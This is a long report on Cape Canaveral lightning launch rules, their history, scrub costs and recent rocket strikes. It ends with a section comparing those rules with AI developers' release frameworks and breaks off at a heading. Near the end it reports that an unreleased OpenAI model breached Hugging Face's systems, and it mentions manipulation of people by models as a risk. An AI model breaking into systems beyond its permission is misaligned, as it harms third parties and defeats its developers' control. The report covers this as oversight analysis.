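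A broader reassessment was under way by early March 2021, when Spaceflight Now published *Launch companies, range teams reassessing Cape Canaveral weather rules*, though the article does not connect it with the 2020 scrub. Of the 55 launch opportunities at the Cape that had gone into a countdown in the previous twelve months, 32 had ended in a launch. Weather was only one of the reasons the others had not. One of the ideas needed no change to the rules. SpaceX had prepared two flight plans for a launch of its Starlink internet satellites, one for 3:24 a.m. and one for 5:42 a.m., so that bad weather at the first time would not delay the launch by a whole day. That works for Starlink because its satellites fly in 72 orbital planes, whereas a flight to the space station has to reach one particular orbit.

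### The ten criteria

The 2017 version of NASA's standard was current when SpaceX scrubbed. NASA replaced it in September 2023 with NASA-STD-4010A, which has the same ten criteria with some details changed. In this summary, distances are in nautical miles (nmi, 1.85 km each) from the flight path, and "cold" means all the cloud within 5 nmi of the path is colder than 0 °C.

| Criterion | What stops a launch | Main exceptions |
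|---|---|---|
| Lightning | Lightning within 10 nmi in the last 30 minutes, or any lightning in that time from a thunderstorm within 10 nmi | The cloud is now more than 10 nmi away, and field readings near the path and the flash have stayed below 1,000 V/m for 15 minutes |
| Surface electric field | A reading of 1,000 V/m or more within 5 nmi in the last 15 minutes | Below 1,500 V/m, if nearby clouds are transparent or low and warm; above that, one isolated high reading with no opaque cloud within 10 nmi |
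| Cumulus clouds | Flight through a cloud whose top is at +5 °C or colder; within 5 nmi if the top is at −10 °C or colder; within 10 nmi at −20 °C or colder | Flight through a cloud with its top warmer than −5 °C, if it has no precipitation and nearby readings have stayed between −100 and +500 V/m for 15 minutes |
| Attached anvil clouds | Flight through or within 3 nmi; within 5 nmi for 3 hours after lightning; within 10 nmi for 30 minutes after lightning | Up to 3 nmi, a cold cloud with an MRR below 7.5 dBZ; farther out, a cloud entirely colder than 0 °C |
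| Detached anvil clouds | Flight through until 3 hours after it detached and 4 hours after any lightning in it; within 3 nmi for 3 hours after lightning; within 10 nmi for 30 minutes | The same temperature and radar tests; within 3 nmi, low field readings and a weak echo can cut the wait to 30 minutes |
| Debris clouds | Flight through or within 3 nmi for 3 hours after the cloud forms, detaches or produces lightning | A cold cloud with an MRR below 7.5 dBZ; outside the cloud, low field readings and a weak echo |
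| Disturbed weather | Flight through cloud in a weather system with tops colder than 0 °C, if there is moderate or melting precipitation within 5 nmi | None |
| Thick cloud layers | Flight through a layer at least 4,500 feet (1.4 km) thick, with any part between 0 and −20 °C | High ice cloud that never touched a convective cloud, or a weak radar echo |
| Smoke plumes | Flight through a cumulus cloud that grew from smoke, until 60 minutes after it separates from the plume | None |
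| Triboelectrification | Flight through cloud at −10 °C or colder at 910 m/s or less | A treated or tested rocket, which Ares I-X was not |

The standard sets no waiting time after which a rocket may fly through an attached anvil, which makes sense because the storm can keep feeding charge into it. The launch team has to show that the cloud is cold and has a weak radar echo, or wait until the anvil moves away or detaches.

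Like the earlier VAHIRR test, the radar test is not valid close to an active storm. It can be used only if no point in the flight path is within 10 nmi of either an echo of 35 dBZ or more at or above the freezing level, or lightning from the last five minutes.

A team also has to know how far a lightning flash extends, because the standard defines lightning as the whole discharge with all its branches. A flash that starts in a storm 15 nmi from the flight path counts as nearby if one branch comes within 10 nmi of the path.

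The public usually sees a much shorter list than the full standard. NASA's fact sheet on weather criteria for Crew Dragon (2021) simply forbids a launch within 10 nmi of a detached anvil. The full standard allows a rocket to fly through one if the cloud is cold enough and its radar echo is weak enough. Read alone, the fact sheet makes the rules look much stricter than they are.

### What the launch team must prove

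The standard still requires "clear and convincing evidence" that no criterion is violated. In American law, this is a higher standard of proof than "more likely than not" and a lower one than "beyond reasonable doubt". The launch standard does not assign it a probability. *Launch Forecast FAQs*, published by Space Launch Delta 45, the Space Force unit that runs the Cape's launch range, applies the test to the weather officers themselves, who must be "clear and convinced" before they declare the weather "go".

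Much of the standard's detail tells a team what to do when the evidence is mixed:

- If it is unclear which criterion covers a cloud, the team must apply every one that might.
- If visual and radar tests disagree about whether a cloud is transparent, the more restrictive result counts.
- If an observer sees rain falling from a cloud, a radar reading below the limit for rain does not cancel the observation.
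- The team may not use the Sun or the Moon to judge transparency, presumably because both are bright enough to shine through fairly thick cloud.
- The team must allow for the radar's limited resolution when it locates the edge of a cloud.

The duty to use every relevant measurement is strictest when a team wants an exception. The team must include every reading in the box of air where it calculates the MRR, and readings from every field mill close enough to matter. Each field reading is a one-minute average, so a momentary spike does not stop a launch by itself. The team may not estimate the field between two mills.

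In one case the standard makes a favourable assumption. If observers can see the base of a cloud layer but not its top, and radar finds no echo of 0 dBZ or more, the team treats the layer's thickness as zero. This is consistent with "Prove It's Safe" because the missing echo is evidence that the electric field is weak. Without a rule like this, a team could rarely clear a layer it could see only from below.

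The 2023 revision added a section on clouds that touch each other, which are harder to classify. In general, the team must treat the joined clouds as one volume and apply the strictest criterion. If an anvil merges with a small cumulus cloud, however, the team may assess each separately. Otherwise, a harmless cumulus cloud touching a long anvil could bring the whole anvil under the cumulus rule.

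### Asking for a different rule

An operator that wants to follow its own criteria must meet the same burden of proof to show that they are at least as safe, but it has months to prepare its case instead of minutes.

A tougher rocket is the most obvious basis for such a proposal. In 2021 Hans Koenigsmann, a senior adviser at SpaceX, said the company wanted to make its rockets less susceptible to lightning, verify that this worked, and then adapt the weather rules. He warned that modifying the rockets might make them heavier. Scott Henderson of Blue Origin, another rocket company, wanted to be able to launch whenever an aeroplane could take off from Orlando. NASA had the same ambitions for Ares I, and Koenigsmann had the steps in the right order.

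Better measurements are another possible basis. Kohn-Rich, Cashin and Cates (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, quote members of the Lightning Advisory Panel, who thought the best way to ensure safety and gain launch opportunities was to combine an instrumented aircraft with the field mills on the ground. In 2017 the panel drafted preliminary rules for demonstrating such a system, but it needed more measurements from inside clouds to set safe limits. Kohn-Rich and her co-authors work for the Aerospace Corporation, which advises the government on space systems. They propose a mobile kit with a weather radar, a control trailer, and a jet or drone that carries field mills.

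Their estimate of the benefit seems too high. They present a 20 percent cut in scrubs as what the kit might achieve. Yet by their own count, the rules on triggered lightning caused 19 percent of the scrubs at the Cape between January 2020 and early February 2021, so the kit would fall just short of 20 percent even if it prevented every one of them. They also cite an earlier study, which estimated that direct measurements could avoid up to 20 percent of violations of the lightning rules. If scrubs fell in proportion, the saving would be

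0.19 × 0.20 ≈ 0.04,

or about 4 percent of all scrubs. That may still be worth paying for at a busy range, where each delay can upset the launches behind it.

### One invented launch day

Suppose a launch team at the Cape is ready to fly at 3:00 p.m. on a summer afternoon. A thunderstorm that grew along the sea breeze is 8 nmi from the flight path and moving away at 12 nmi per hour. Its top is far colder than −20 °C, and its core, 9 nmi away, has a radar reflectivity of 45 dBZ above the freezing level. The last lightning was at 2:48, within 10 nmi of the flight path. A field mill 4 nmi from the path read 1,300 V/m at 2:52, and every reading since has been below 1,000 V/m.

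The storm's anvil covers the flight path and is entirely at −20 °C or colder. The highest MRR near the path is 5 dBZ. The rocket has a conductive coating that satisfies the triboelectrification rule.

| Criterion | Situation at 3:00 p.m. | When it clears |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning | Violated: a flash within 10 nmi 12 minutes ago | 3:18 |
| Surface electric field | Violated: 1,300 V/m 8 minutes ago, with cold clouds nearby | 3:07 |
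| Cumulus clouds | Violated: a very cold cloud top within 10 nmi | Just after 3:10, when the storm is more than 10 nmi away |
| Attached anvil clouds | Violated: the anvil is cold and its echo weak, but the storm's core is too close for the radar test to count | Just after 3:05, when the core is more than 10 nmi away |
| Disturbed weather | Satisfied: a sea breeze does not count as disturbed weather | Already clear |
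| Triboelectrification | Satisfied: the rocket is treated | Already clear |
| The other four | Satisfied: no such clouds | Already clear |

The earliest launch time is 3:18, if the radar and field readings stay low. The lightning rule has an exception for a storm that has moved more than 10 nmi away, which might allow a launch a few minutes earlier. A careful team would not use it here, because the anvil overhead is arguably part of the cloud that produced the flash.

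A rocket that could launch only at 3:00 would have to scrub, much as Crew Dragon did in 2020, but one with an hour-long window could launch at 3:18 and fly under and then through the anvil. Before the radar test entered the rules in 2005, the anvil alone would have prevented this launch for as long as it stayed attached and overhead.

A small change in the weather can greatly affect the launch time. If a new flash at 3:12 sends one branch along the anvil to within 10 nmi of the flight path, the 30-minute wait restarts and the launch moves to 3:42.

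If instead a patch of the anvil near the path returns 8 dBZ, the radar test fails. The anvil rule then has no set time at which it clears, so the team has to wait for the patch to weaken or move. Suppose the anvil detaches from the storm at 3:20 with the patch still there. The rocket may fly through it without passing the radar test only after three hours, at 6:20, and only if the detached anvil has produced no lightning. A difference of 3 dBZ in one part of a cloud can therefore delay a launch by hours.

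### How the limits have changed

NASA applied the 1970 rules to Apollo. In 1987 each rocket programme had its own list, so the second column of limits below combines the Atlas-Centaur rules with the ones that followed the accident. The 2017 limits come from NASA's first standard.

| Limit | 1970 | Late 1980s to early 1990s | 2017 | 2023 | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness of a layer cloud that reaches freezing temperatures | 6,000 feet | 5,000 feet (Atlas-Centaur, 1987) | 4,500 feet | 4,500 feet | Tighter, then tighter again |
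| Radar exception for thick layers | None | None | No echo of 0 dBZ or more within 5 nmi | The same, or an MRR below 7.5 dBZ within 2 nmi for an hour | Looser, then looser again |
| Electric field at the ground | No limit | 1,000 V/m | 1,000 V/m, or 1,500 V/m with only harmless cloud | The same, with an exception for one isolated high reading | Tighter, then looser twice |
| Top of a cumulus cloud in the flight path | 10,000 feet | The +5 °C level | The −5 °C level, with conditions | The same | Tighter or looser by season, then looser |
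| Distance from a tall storm cloud | 5 miles (8 km) | 3 miles (5 km) (Atlas-Centaur, 1987) | 10 nmi (18.5 km) | 10 nmi | Looser, then tighter |
| Attached anvil | Stay 3 miles (5 km) away | Treat it as part of the storm | Fly through if it is cold and its MRR is below 7.5 dBZ | The same | Tighter, then looser |
| Fronts and other disturbed weather | No flight through cold-front or squall-line cloud above 10,000 feet | No such limit on the Atlas-Centaur list | No flight through cloud with freezing tops and moderate or melting precipitation nearby | The same, but tropical waves count and sea breezes do not | Looser, then tighter, then a clarification |

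The changes in the two rows on layer clouds work together. The thickness limit fell from 6,000 to 4,500 feet, which brought more harmless clouds under a rule that already stopped many safe launches. The radar exception now lets a team clear such clouds. A low thickness limit with a good exception is safer than a high limit without one, because the team has to check the cloud before the rocket flies through it.

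The effect of the new cumulus limit depended on the season. According to NASA's 2008 fact sheet *Space Shuttle Weather Launch Commit Criteria*, the average height of the +5 °C level at the Cape is 9,000 feet in January and 12,000 feet in July. The old limit of 10,000 feet falls between the two.

The 2023 standard broadened the definition of the flight path, a change that is easy to miss. In the 2017 standard, the flight path was the planned path plus an allowance for normal errors in guidance and performance. The 2023 definition adds the places where a malfunctioning rocket might go while its flight safety system, which would destroy it, could still be vulnerable to lightning. Every distance in the standard is measured from the flight path, so the broader definition makes nearly all the rules somewhat tighter. It also fits the rules' purpose better, since the safety system matters most when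 the rocket is off course.

Cloud layers now count as one if rain or snow connects them, and the team must measure their combined thickness from the lowest base to the highest top. Under the 2017 definition, only cloud could connect them. The change would have mattered for Atlas-Centaur 67, which flew in heavy rain through layers that the team could perhaps have regarded as separate.

The new exception for field readings of 1,500 V/m or more is narrow. Only one mill within 5 nmi of the path may show such a reading, at least two working mills must be within 3 nmi of it, and all the other readings in that circle must be below 1,000 V/m. No opaque cloud may be within 10 nmi, and all these conditions must have held for 15 minutes. A faulty instrument or a shallow patch of charge near the ground, like the one that almost scrubbed a Shuttle launch in 1996, would fit that pattern, but a charged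 cloud would not.

The 2023 standard also changed the height at which a strong echo nearby makes the radar test invalid, from above 4 km in the 2017 test to at or above the freezing level. At the Cape that level averages about 3.7 km in January and 4.6 km in July, so the condition became slightly tighter in winter and slightly looser in summer.

In 2021 Brigadier General Stephen Purdy, who commanded the range, said that the weather team was working to relax the cumulus rule. The 2023 revision did not change the cumulus distances. NASA's standards site still listed the 2023 version as active in August 2026.

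### Who decides what

In the days before a launch, the 45th Weather Squadron forecasts the probability that the weather will violate a lightning rule or certain limits set by the launch company. Managers can use the forecast to decide whether to start fuelling, but the weather at liftoff determines whether the launch is legal.

The whole weather team is on watch from at least three hours before launch, a member told Meteorological Technology International. If a cloud violates a rule, the officer declares "no-go", names the rule and estimates when it will clear. The final call comes about a minute before launch, but the team can still stop the countdown until about five seconds before. The squadron has also been developing software that compares radar and lightning data with the rocket's path and alerts the officer to violations. According to the U.S. Space Force's *45th WS enhances launch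 weather ops*, the officer will still make the final evaluation.

The launch director can hold or scrub for any reason, even if the weather officer is "go", but cannot launch when the weather violates a lightning rule. Two sources seem to disagree about the launch company's power because each describes only part of this arrangement. Washington Examiner's *The space weather experts who give the go-ahead on when to launch* states that the customer makes the final decision. NASASpaceflight's *Why those sometimes annoying launch, landing weather rules exist* (2020) describes the lightning rules as range safety requirements on which launch providers have no input. Companies do have some influence over the rules, because in 2006 they were among the organisations that had to agree to a change.

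The range has this authority because lightning could disable the electronics that would destroy a rocket if it flew off course towards people. The company or its customer sets the limits that mainly protect the mission. For example, Crew Dragon also needed acceptable weather at dozens of places in the Atlantic where the capsule might land after an emergency, as Bennett (2020) explained in National Geographic.

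Before a launch, the FAA decides whether a commercial operator's plan for avoiding lightning is good enough for a licence, and the Space Force sets the requirements for its own launches in a safety manual. Both refer to NASA's standard. NASA does not make the standard mandatory across the agency, but a programme can adopt it by citing it in its requirements or contracts.

A NASA programme may tailor the criteria with a technical authority's approval, but it must record the changes. The standard includes a table of all 35 requirements, in which the programme can mark whether each one applies and explain why. This gives the programme an alternative to simply deleting a rule, as the Shuttle's managers did with the triboelectrification rule. Tailoring changes only NASA's requirements, so a programme that launches from the Cape would still have to satisfy the Space Force.

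Waiving a lightning rule during a countdown, once routine for the Shuttle, is riskier than using exceptions set in advance. The 2023 standard contains no procedure for launch-day waivers. Instead, it has exceptions that each require a team to make a measurement. These exceptions serve much of the purpose that waivers once did, but experts decide beforehand what evidence is enough.

The Shuttle's 2008 criteria included a compromise, though only for fuelling. Crews could not begin to fill the tank if the chance of lightning within 5 nautical miles during the first hour was above 20 percent. The launch director could make an exception only after consulting the weather officer and getting the safety director's agreement, so at least no one could waive the limit alone.

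Discretion to stop a launch has never needed such controls. The Shuttle's "Good Sense Rule" let the launch director hold for a hazard not on the list. The 2023 wording is firmer, in that the person with final authority must decide whether a reported condition is a lightning hazard to the rocket and must not launch if it is.

### The cargo flight of May 2026

Six years after the Crew Dragon scrub, weather also delayed SpaceX and NASA's launch of a Cargo Dragon carrying 6,500 pounds (2,900 kg) of supplies to the space station. Spaceflight Now's *For a second time, poor weather scrubs Cargo Dragon mission launch* (2026) describes two scrubs in two days. A slow-moving front was crossing Florida, and the forecast for 12 May gave only a 35 percent chance of acceptable weather. The team scrubbed that evening's attempt well before fuelling.

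The next day's forecast started at 60 percent and at one point fell to 10 percent. The team fuelled the rocket anyway and continued the countdown into the final minute, when it found that launching would violate the cumulus cloud rule. Continuing that far was reasonable because a cumulus cloud can drift out of range within minutes, and the forecast did not settle whether one would be too close at liftoff. SpaceX and NASA then moved the launch to 15 May.

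## The record since 1987 and the Soyuz strike of 2019: have the rules worked?

Scrubs like the two in May 2026 make sense only if the rules prevent lightning strikes. The main evidence that they do is the record since 1987. NASA's 2023 standard states that no launch vehicle in the United States has encountered or triggered lightning since Atlas-Centaur 67.

That record seems to have held since. In July 2026, Live Science's *Chinese rocket hit by rare midair lightning strike moments after launch* listed notable strikes on rockets, and none of them hit an American rocket in flight after 1987. The list includes the Artemis I Moon rocket in 2022, but that rocket was on the launch pad, months before liftoff, and the lightning rules protect rockets during ascent. The list is only a journalist's selection, though, and the article says nobody knows how many rockets lightning has struck.

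A strike during a launch from Cape Canaveral would be hard to miss. According to Roeder and McNamara, by 2006 the sensors there detected nearly all lightning within 100 km and could locate a discharge inside a cloud to within about 100 m. But a harmless strike at a smaller spaceport with less equipment might go undetected.

### What a clean record can prove

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of launches. Roeder and McNamara put the Cape's traffic at about 30 launches a year in 2006, and Spaceflight Now reported 32 for the twelve months to February 2021. At 30 a year, there would have been 1,080 launches in the 36 years between the accident and NASA's statement. This rough estimate leaves out Vandenberg and other sites, and it includes Trident missile tests, which follow different requirements. We can round it to 1,000, since a true number of 800 or 1,300 would not change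 anything important.

Suppose that every launch has the same chance *p* of a strike. The chance of *n* launches in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest strike rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 1,000 launches, the upper bound is 0.3 percent, or one strike in about 330 launches. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no strikes at all would have been below 5 percent.

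The record is nowhere near long enough to confirm the range's target of at most one strike in 10,000 launches:

| Launches without a strike | 95% upper bound on the strike rate | Time needed at 30 launches a year | Time needed at one launch a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 years | 3 months |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 33 years | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 330 years | 27 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 1,000 years | 82 years |

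The record is enough to rule out bad rules, but not to distinguish good rules from mediocre ones. If each launch had a 1 percent chance of a strike, the chance of 1,000 launches without one would be about 1 in 23,000. If the risk per launch were 1 in 1,000, ten times the target, the chance of a clean record would still be 37 percent.

The calculation also assumes the rules never changed. To judge whether the radar exception for anvil clouds is safe, you would have to count only the launches that relied on it. If there have been 50, the upper bound for those launches is 6 percent.

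The rules can contain a mistake for years without a rocket being struck. Until 2003, they placed the edge of a cloud on radar at 10 dBZ. Research flights in 2000 and 2001 found electric fields strong enough to trigger lightning in areas where the echo was close to 5 dBZ, which the rules treated as outside the cloud. Roeder and McNamara report that the definition was immediately changed to 0 dBZ. Before the change, a team relying on radar could have sent a rocket through dangerous cloud without breaking any rule, and the clean record did not reveal the problem.

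### How many strikes did the rules prevent?

The upper bound applies to the risk under the rules. It doesn't measure how many strikes the rules prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened to the rockets that stayed on the ground. The record would look the same if all of them could have flown safely.

The years before 1987 offer a rough comparison. In the 17 years after Apollo 12, lightning struck one American rocket, Atlas-Centaur 67, and may have struck another in 1976. At that rate, you would expect two to four strikes in the 36 years to 2023. The chance of none would be about 12 percent if you count only the certain strike, and 1.5 percent if you count both.

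That is fairly good evidence of a real improvement, but it assumes a similar number of launches per year in both periods. Forecasters also got better training, so the stricter rules may not explain all of the improvement. And NASA already had looser lightning rules before 1987, so the comparison can't show what would happen with no rules at all.

Some rockets from other countries have flown in weather that an American launch team would probably have avoided, so they provide a different kind of comparison.

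### The Soyuz launch of 27 May 2019

At 9:23 a.m. Moscow time on 27 May 2019, a Soyuz-2.1b rocket carrying a Glonass-M navigation satellite lifted off from Plesetsk, a military launch site about 800 km north of Moscow. Rain had begun about five minutes earlier, and lightning struck the rocket about ten seconds into the flight, according to Russian military television reports cited in RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz-2 rocket launches the 58th GLONASS mission*. The Moscow Times (2019) puts the strike at 14 seconds. Either way, it came much earlier in the flight than the strikes on Apollo 12 and Atlas-Centaur 67. The rocket was still so low that video showed lightning hitting both it and the tip of a lightning pole at the pad.

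TASS's *Lightning hits Soyuz carrier rocket during launch from Plesetsk spaceport* quoted a space industry source as saying that telemetry had recorded lightning strikes on the third stage and the nose fairing, the shell that protects the satellite. The rocket kept working, and about three and a half hours after liftoff its upper stage released the satellite into orbit about 19,000 km above the Earth. Spaceflight Now (2019) reported that ground controllers were in contact with the satellite and that its systems were working normally.

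Russian officials presented the strike as a success. Major-General Nikolai Nestechuk, the head of Plesetsk, called his forces "all-weather troops" and said the flight further proved that lightning could not damage Russia's aerospace weapons. Dmitry Rogozin, who led the space agency Roscosmos, congratulated the launch team and said lightning was no obstacle to them. The source quoted by TASS said that Soyuz vehicles had built-in protection.

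None of these statements mentioned a limit on electric fields or nearby clouds. Whatever Plesetsk's written weather rules were, in practice they allowed a launch on schedule into rain and cloud, and Nestechuk described the launch as normal.

The American rules would probably have stopped the 2019 Soyuz launch. Live Science reported that James Dye of the Lightning Advisory Panel, speaking at a scientific meeting later that year, pointed to the dark, rainy sky and to signs of strong electric fields at the ground. "In reality, it shouldn't have been launched," he said. Dye had helped to write the American rules and was speaking with hindsight. But if the field near the pad had reached 1,000 V/m under those clouds, the rule on surface fields would have prohibited the launch.

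The Soyuz strike is evidence that the rules address a real hazard, because lightning hit a modern rocket that flew in the kind of weather the rules are meant to keep launches out of.

### The Long March strike of July 2026

Lightning struck another rocket on 23 July 2026. A Long March 3B lifted off at about 8 p.m. from Xichang in southwest China with a satellite that relays signals for spacecraft, including China's space station. About 30 seconds later, lightning flashed around the rocket and through its exhaust plume towards the ground. Hundreds of spectators were watching, many with raincoats and umbrellas. Tingley (2026) reported in *Lightning strike on Chinese rocket captured in epic launch photo* that the rocket still delivered its satellite to the intended orbit.

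CASC, the state-owned company behind the rocket, did not mention the lightning. Its *China launches new data relay satellite* (2026) records a successful flight, the 658th of the Long March series. If nobody had filmed or photographed the strike, the public might never have heard about it. Others may have gone unseen on darker nights or inside thicker cloud, so we can't infer a Chinese strike rate of one in 658.

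Foreign launches are also an imperfect comparison because some of them follow American-style rules. NASA says that launch operators around the world use its criteria "in whole or part", but does not say which operators or which parts.

### How often does a strike destroy a rocket?

The four best-documented strikes in flight hit Apollo 12, Atlas-Centaur 67, the Soyuz and the Long March. Only Atlas-Centaur 67 was lost. One in four is a poor estimate of the chance that a strike causes a loss, because with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from less than 1 percent to about 80 percent. The true figure is probably below one in four, since a strike that destroys a rocket is much harder to overlook than one that does no damage.

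But Nestechuk's claim of proof was badly overstated. If lightning destroyed half of the rockets it hit, there would still be a one-in-four chance that both the Soyuz and the Long March would survive. Apollo 12 also survived a lightning strike, but lightning destroyed another NASA rocket 17 years later.

The two recent flights make it more plausible that engineers can build a rocket to withstand lightning. To rely on that, they would need to know how much current each rocket carried, what path the current took and how close the electronics came to failing.

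### What the rules cost

The lightning rules scrubbed about 5 percent of launches at both the Cape and Vandenberg, according to figures from before the 1998 revision. A more recent figure has to be estimated. In the year to February 2021, 23 of the Cape's 55 countdowns did not end in a launch. If all 23 were scrubs, and the lightning rules caused 19 percent of them, the share Kohn-Rich and colleagues counted for nearly the same period, then the rules caused about four scrubs, or 8 percent of countdowns.

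Four scrubs are too few to show that the rate has risen since the 1990s, but there is no sign that it has fallen, even though several rules became looser. One reason may be the Falcon 9. Spaceflight Now reported that bad weather grounds it more often than other rockets because of its one-second launch windows and SpaceX's busy schedule.

Mark Burger, a launch weather officer at the Cape, told CNN in 2022 that weather of all kinds scrubbed roughly 16 percent of launch attempts, according to New Space Economy. On that basis, the lightning rules would account for a third to a half of weather scrubs. He also said that about two in three attempts launch on time, according to FOX Weather's *Forecasting for a rocket launch begins months before liftoff*.

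The cost of the rules looks modest next to the loss of a rocket. At 30 launches a year and a scrub rate of 5 percent, the rules caused about 54 scrubs in 36 years. Using Roeder and McNamara's figures for the cost of a scrub, those scrubs cost $8 million to $54 million, against $161 million for Atlas-Centaur 67 and its satellite. Even at the top of the range, the rules were worth having if they had a one-in-three chance of preventing one such loss in that time. Adjusting for inflation would favour the rules further, although the total leaves out delays that did not end in a scrub and the effects on later launches.

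Many of these scrubs were probably unnecessary. But even if every rule had the 90 percent false alarm rate estimated for thick cloud layers, about five of the 54 scrubs would still have kept a rocket out of dangerous cloud. That is close to the two to four strikes expected from the record before 1987, but both estimates are crude and the agreement may be luck.

Loosening a rule can also save little money. Roeder and McNamara estimated that the radar exception of 2005 would increase launch opportunities by 30 percent on average when anvil clouds were present, and by up to 800 percent in extreme cases. But they put the savings from avoided scrubs at only $75,000 a year, half the cost of a cheap scrub, because anvil clouds affect only some launches and the exception lets only some of those go ahead.

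### What changes when launches become frequent

More launches mean more scrubs. At 100 launches a year, a 5 percent scrub rate would cost $750,000 to $5 million annually. But the number of rockets the rules protect grows at the same rate, so launching more often does not by itself make the rules less worthwhile.

When a launch range is crowded, a scrub also affects other companies. In the year to February 2021, companies requested 297 launch opportunities at the Cape and the range approved 225. Scott Henderson of Blue Origin said his company had to clear its launch pad whenever a SpaceX booster landed nearby, and that SpaceX would have to clear its landing site when Blue Origin launched. A scrubbed launch needs another slot and may interrupt its neighbours' work a second time. Hans Koenigsmann of SpaceX said the company wanted to go from a launch every two weeks to one a week and eventually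 one a day. Daily launches would leave little room in the schedule for second attempts.

Frequent launches also make a small risk matter more. A range with 100 launches a year would expect one strike a century if the risk per launch were one in 10,000, but one about every three years if it were 0.3 percent, which the record since 1987 cannot rule out.

### Are the rules still too strict?

Members of the panel accept part of the complaint. Dye and colleagues wrote that the rules are conservative and can seriously limit launches even when conditions are harmless. Small rockets must follow the same cloud rules as large ones, although they probably trigger lightning less easily. The two foreign rockets that survived also give companies some reason to think better protection could replace part of the margin.

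The clean record does not show that the rules are too strict, because we would expect one whether they were just strict enough or far too strict. If the risk were exactly at the range's target of 1 in 10,000 per launch, there would be only about a 10 percent chance of any strike in 1,000 launches.

In 2021 Brigadier General Stephen Purdy said the Cape's weather team was trying to shrink its "lightning ring" from 5 miles to 4. He was probably referring to the warning area that protects people working outdoors, because the launch rule uses 10 nautical miles. A smaller warning area could save time in preparing a rocket without exposing it to more lightning during ascent.

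The case for keeping the margins is strongest near active storms, where research aircraft found dangerous electric fields well outside the cloud. Public safety is another reason for caution. The Space Force wanted every company at the Cape to use automated flight termination systems by 2025. These onboard systems detect when a rocket has gone off course and must be destroyed, and they act without a command from an officer on the ground. Lightning that upset both the guidance and the termination system could leave a rocket off course with nothing to stop it. A company that wants to fly closer to storms should have to show that both systems would keep working after a strike.

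The complaint is most convincing for thick cloud layers. That rule gained a radar exception in 2023. If the ranges published how many countdowns had continued because of the exception, and how many the rule still stopped, it would be much easier to tell whether the rule is still too strict.

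## AI release thresholds: how far the lightning rules are a model

Developers of the most capable AI models also set conditions in advance for releasing a model that could do serious harm, and they also face pressure to loosen those conditions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each revised their conditions since the start of 2025. The comparison with lightning rules is this report's own and does not come from these companies, their reviewers or the Lightning Advisory Panel.

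### How a threshold controls a release

The three companies' frameworks work similarly. Each developer names a kind of severe harm, such as a biological attack or a major cyberattack, and describes the level of ability at which a model could make that harm much more likely. It then tests new models for that ability. A model that reaches the level needs stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, limits on who can use the model, or better protection against theft.

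Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from capability levels at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a severe risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic's policy originally tied capability levels to sets of required measures. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and relies more on Risk Reports, in which the company makes its case about how dangerous its models are, and on outside reviews of those reports.

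Reaching a threshold therefore does not usually stop a release the way a thunderstorm stops a launch. The closest lightning rule is the triboelectrification rule, which exempts a rocket if its builder has suitably treated or tested it. OpenAI's handling of Astra in 2026 was similar. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated it the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then released it with stronger safeguards.

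It is much easier to tell whether a rocket has passed than whether an AI model has. An engineer can check the resistivity of a treated surface with a meter. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and people can disagree about whether they do.

### What the developers loosened and tightened

OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously said it would not release any model above medium risk. It would now consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

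The first of these changes is smaller than it sounds. The old framework scored a model's risk after safeguards, so a dangerous model with good enough safeguards could already be rated medium risk. The provision about rivals did loosen the requirements, but OpenAI attached conditions to it in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company would first confirm that the rival's release had changed the risk, announce publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall danger.

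OpenAI said the update to its Preparedness Framework focused more sharply on the most important risks and strengthened the requirements for safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, found its structure more sensible but objected that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure the company had to be that they worked. It argued that the framework was not much of a commitment without that.

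In the same update, OpenAI dropped the risk of models manipulating people from its framework and chose to handle it through terms of service and monitoring instead. Five months later, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that Google DeepMind was expanding the risks it covered to include harmful manipulation. The danger is unlikely to have changed enough in five months to explain these opposite decisions. The Shuttle and Atlas-Centaur programmes differed in a similar way in 1987, when only one of them had a limit on the electric field.

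Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to stop even if other developers continued, and separated what Anthropic would do from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company reasoned that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world might become less safe. That may be true, but testing a model could not confirm it, because it is a claim about competition between developers.

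In exchange, Anthropic added the Risk Reports and a published roadmap for its safety work. Anthropic (2026) said these would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The research group GovAI broadly accepted this trade-off in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice. The panel that reviewed NASA's weather support in 1988 had made a similar argument about rules so strict that launch directors kept waiving them. But GovAI noted that the new documents still relied largely on self-reporting, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

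Google DeepMind tightened its security standard for models that people could misuse in version 3.1 of its safety framework, published on 17 April 2026. The new standard starts from a level defined by the research organisation RAND and adds defences against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. The company said it aimed to stay ahead of emerging risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed the higher standard but called the new governance section thin, as the framework still depended on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

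An accident can also lead to tighter rules, as one did in 1987. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI said it was adding stronger monitoring throughout development and rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023.

### Five points of comparison

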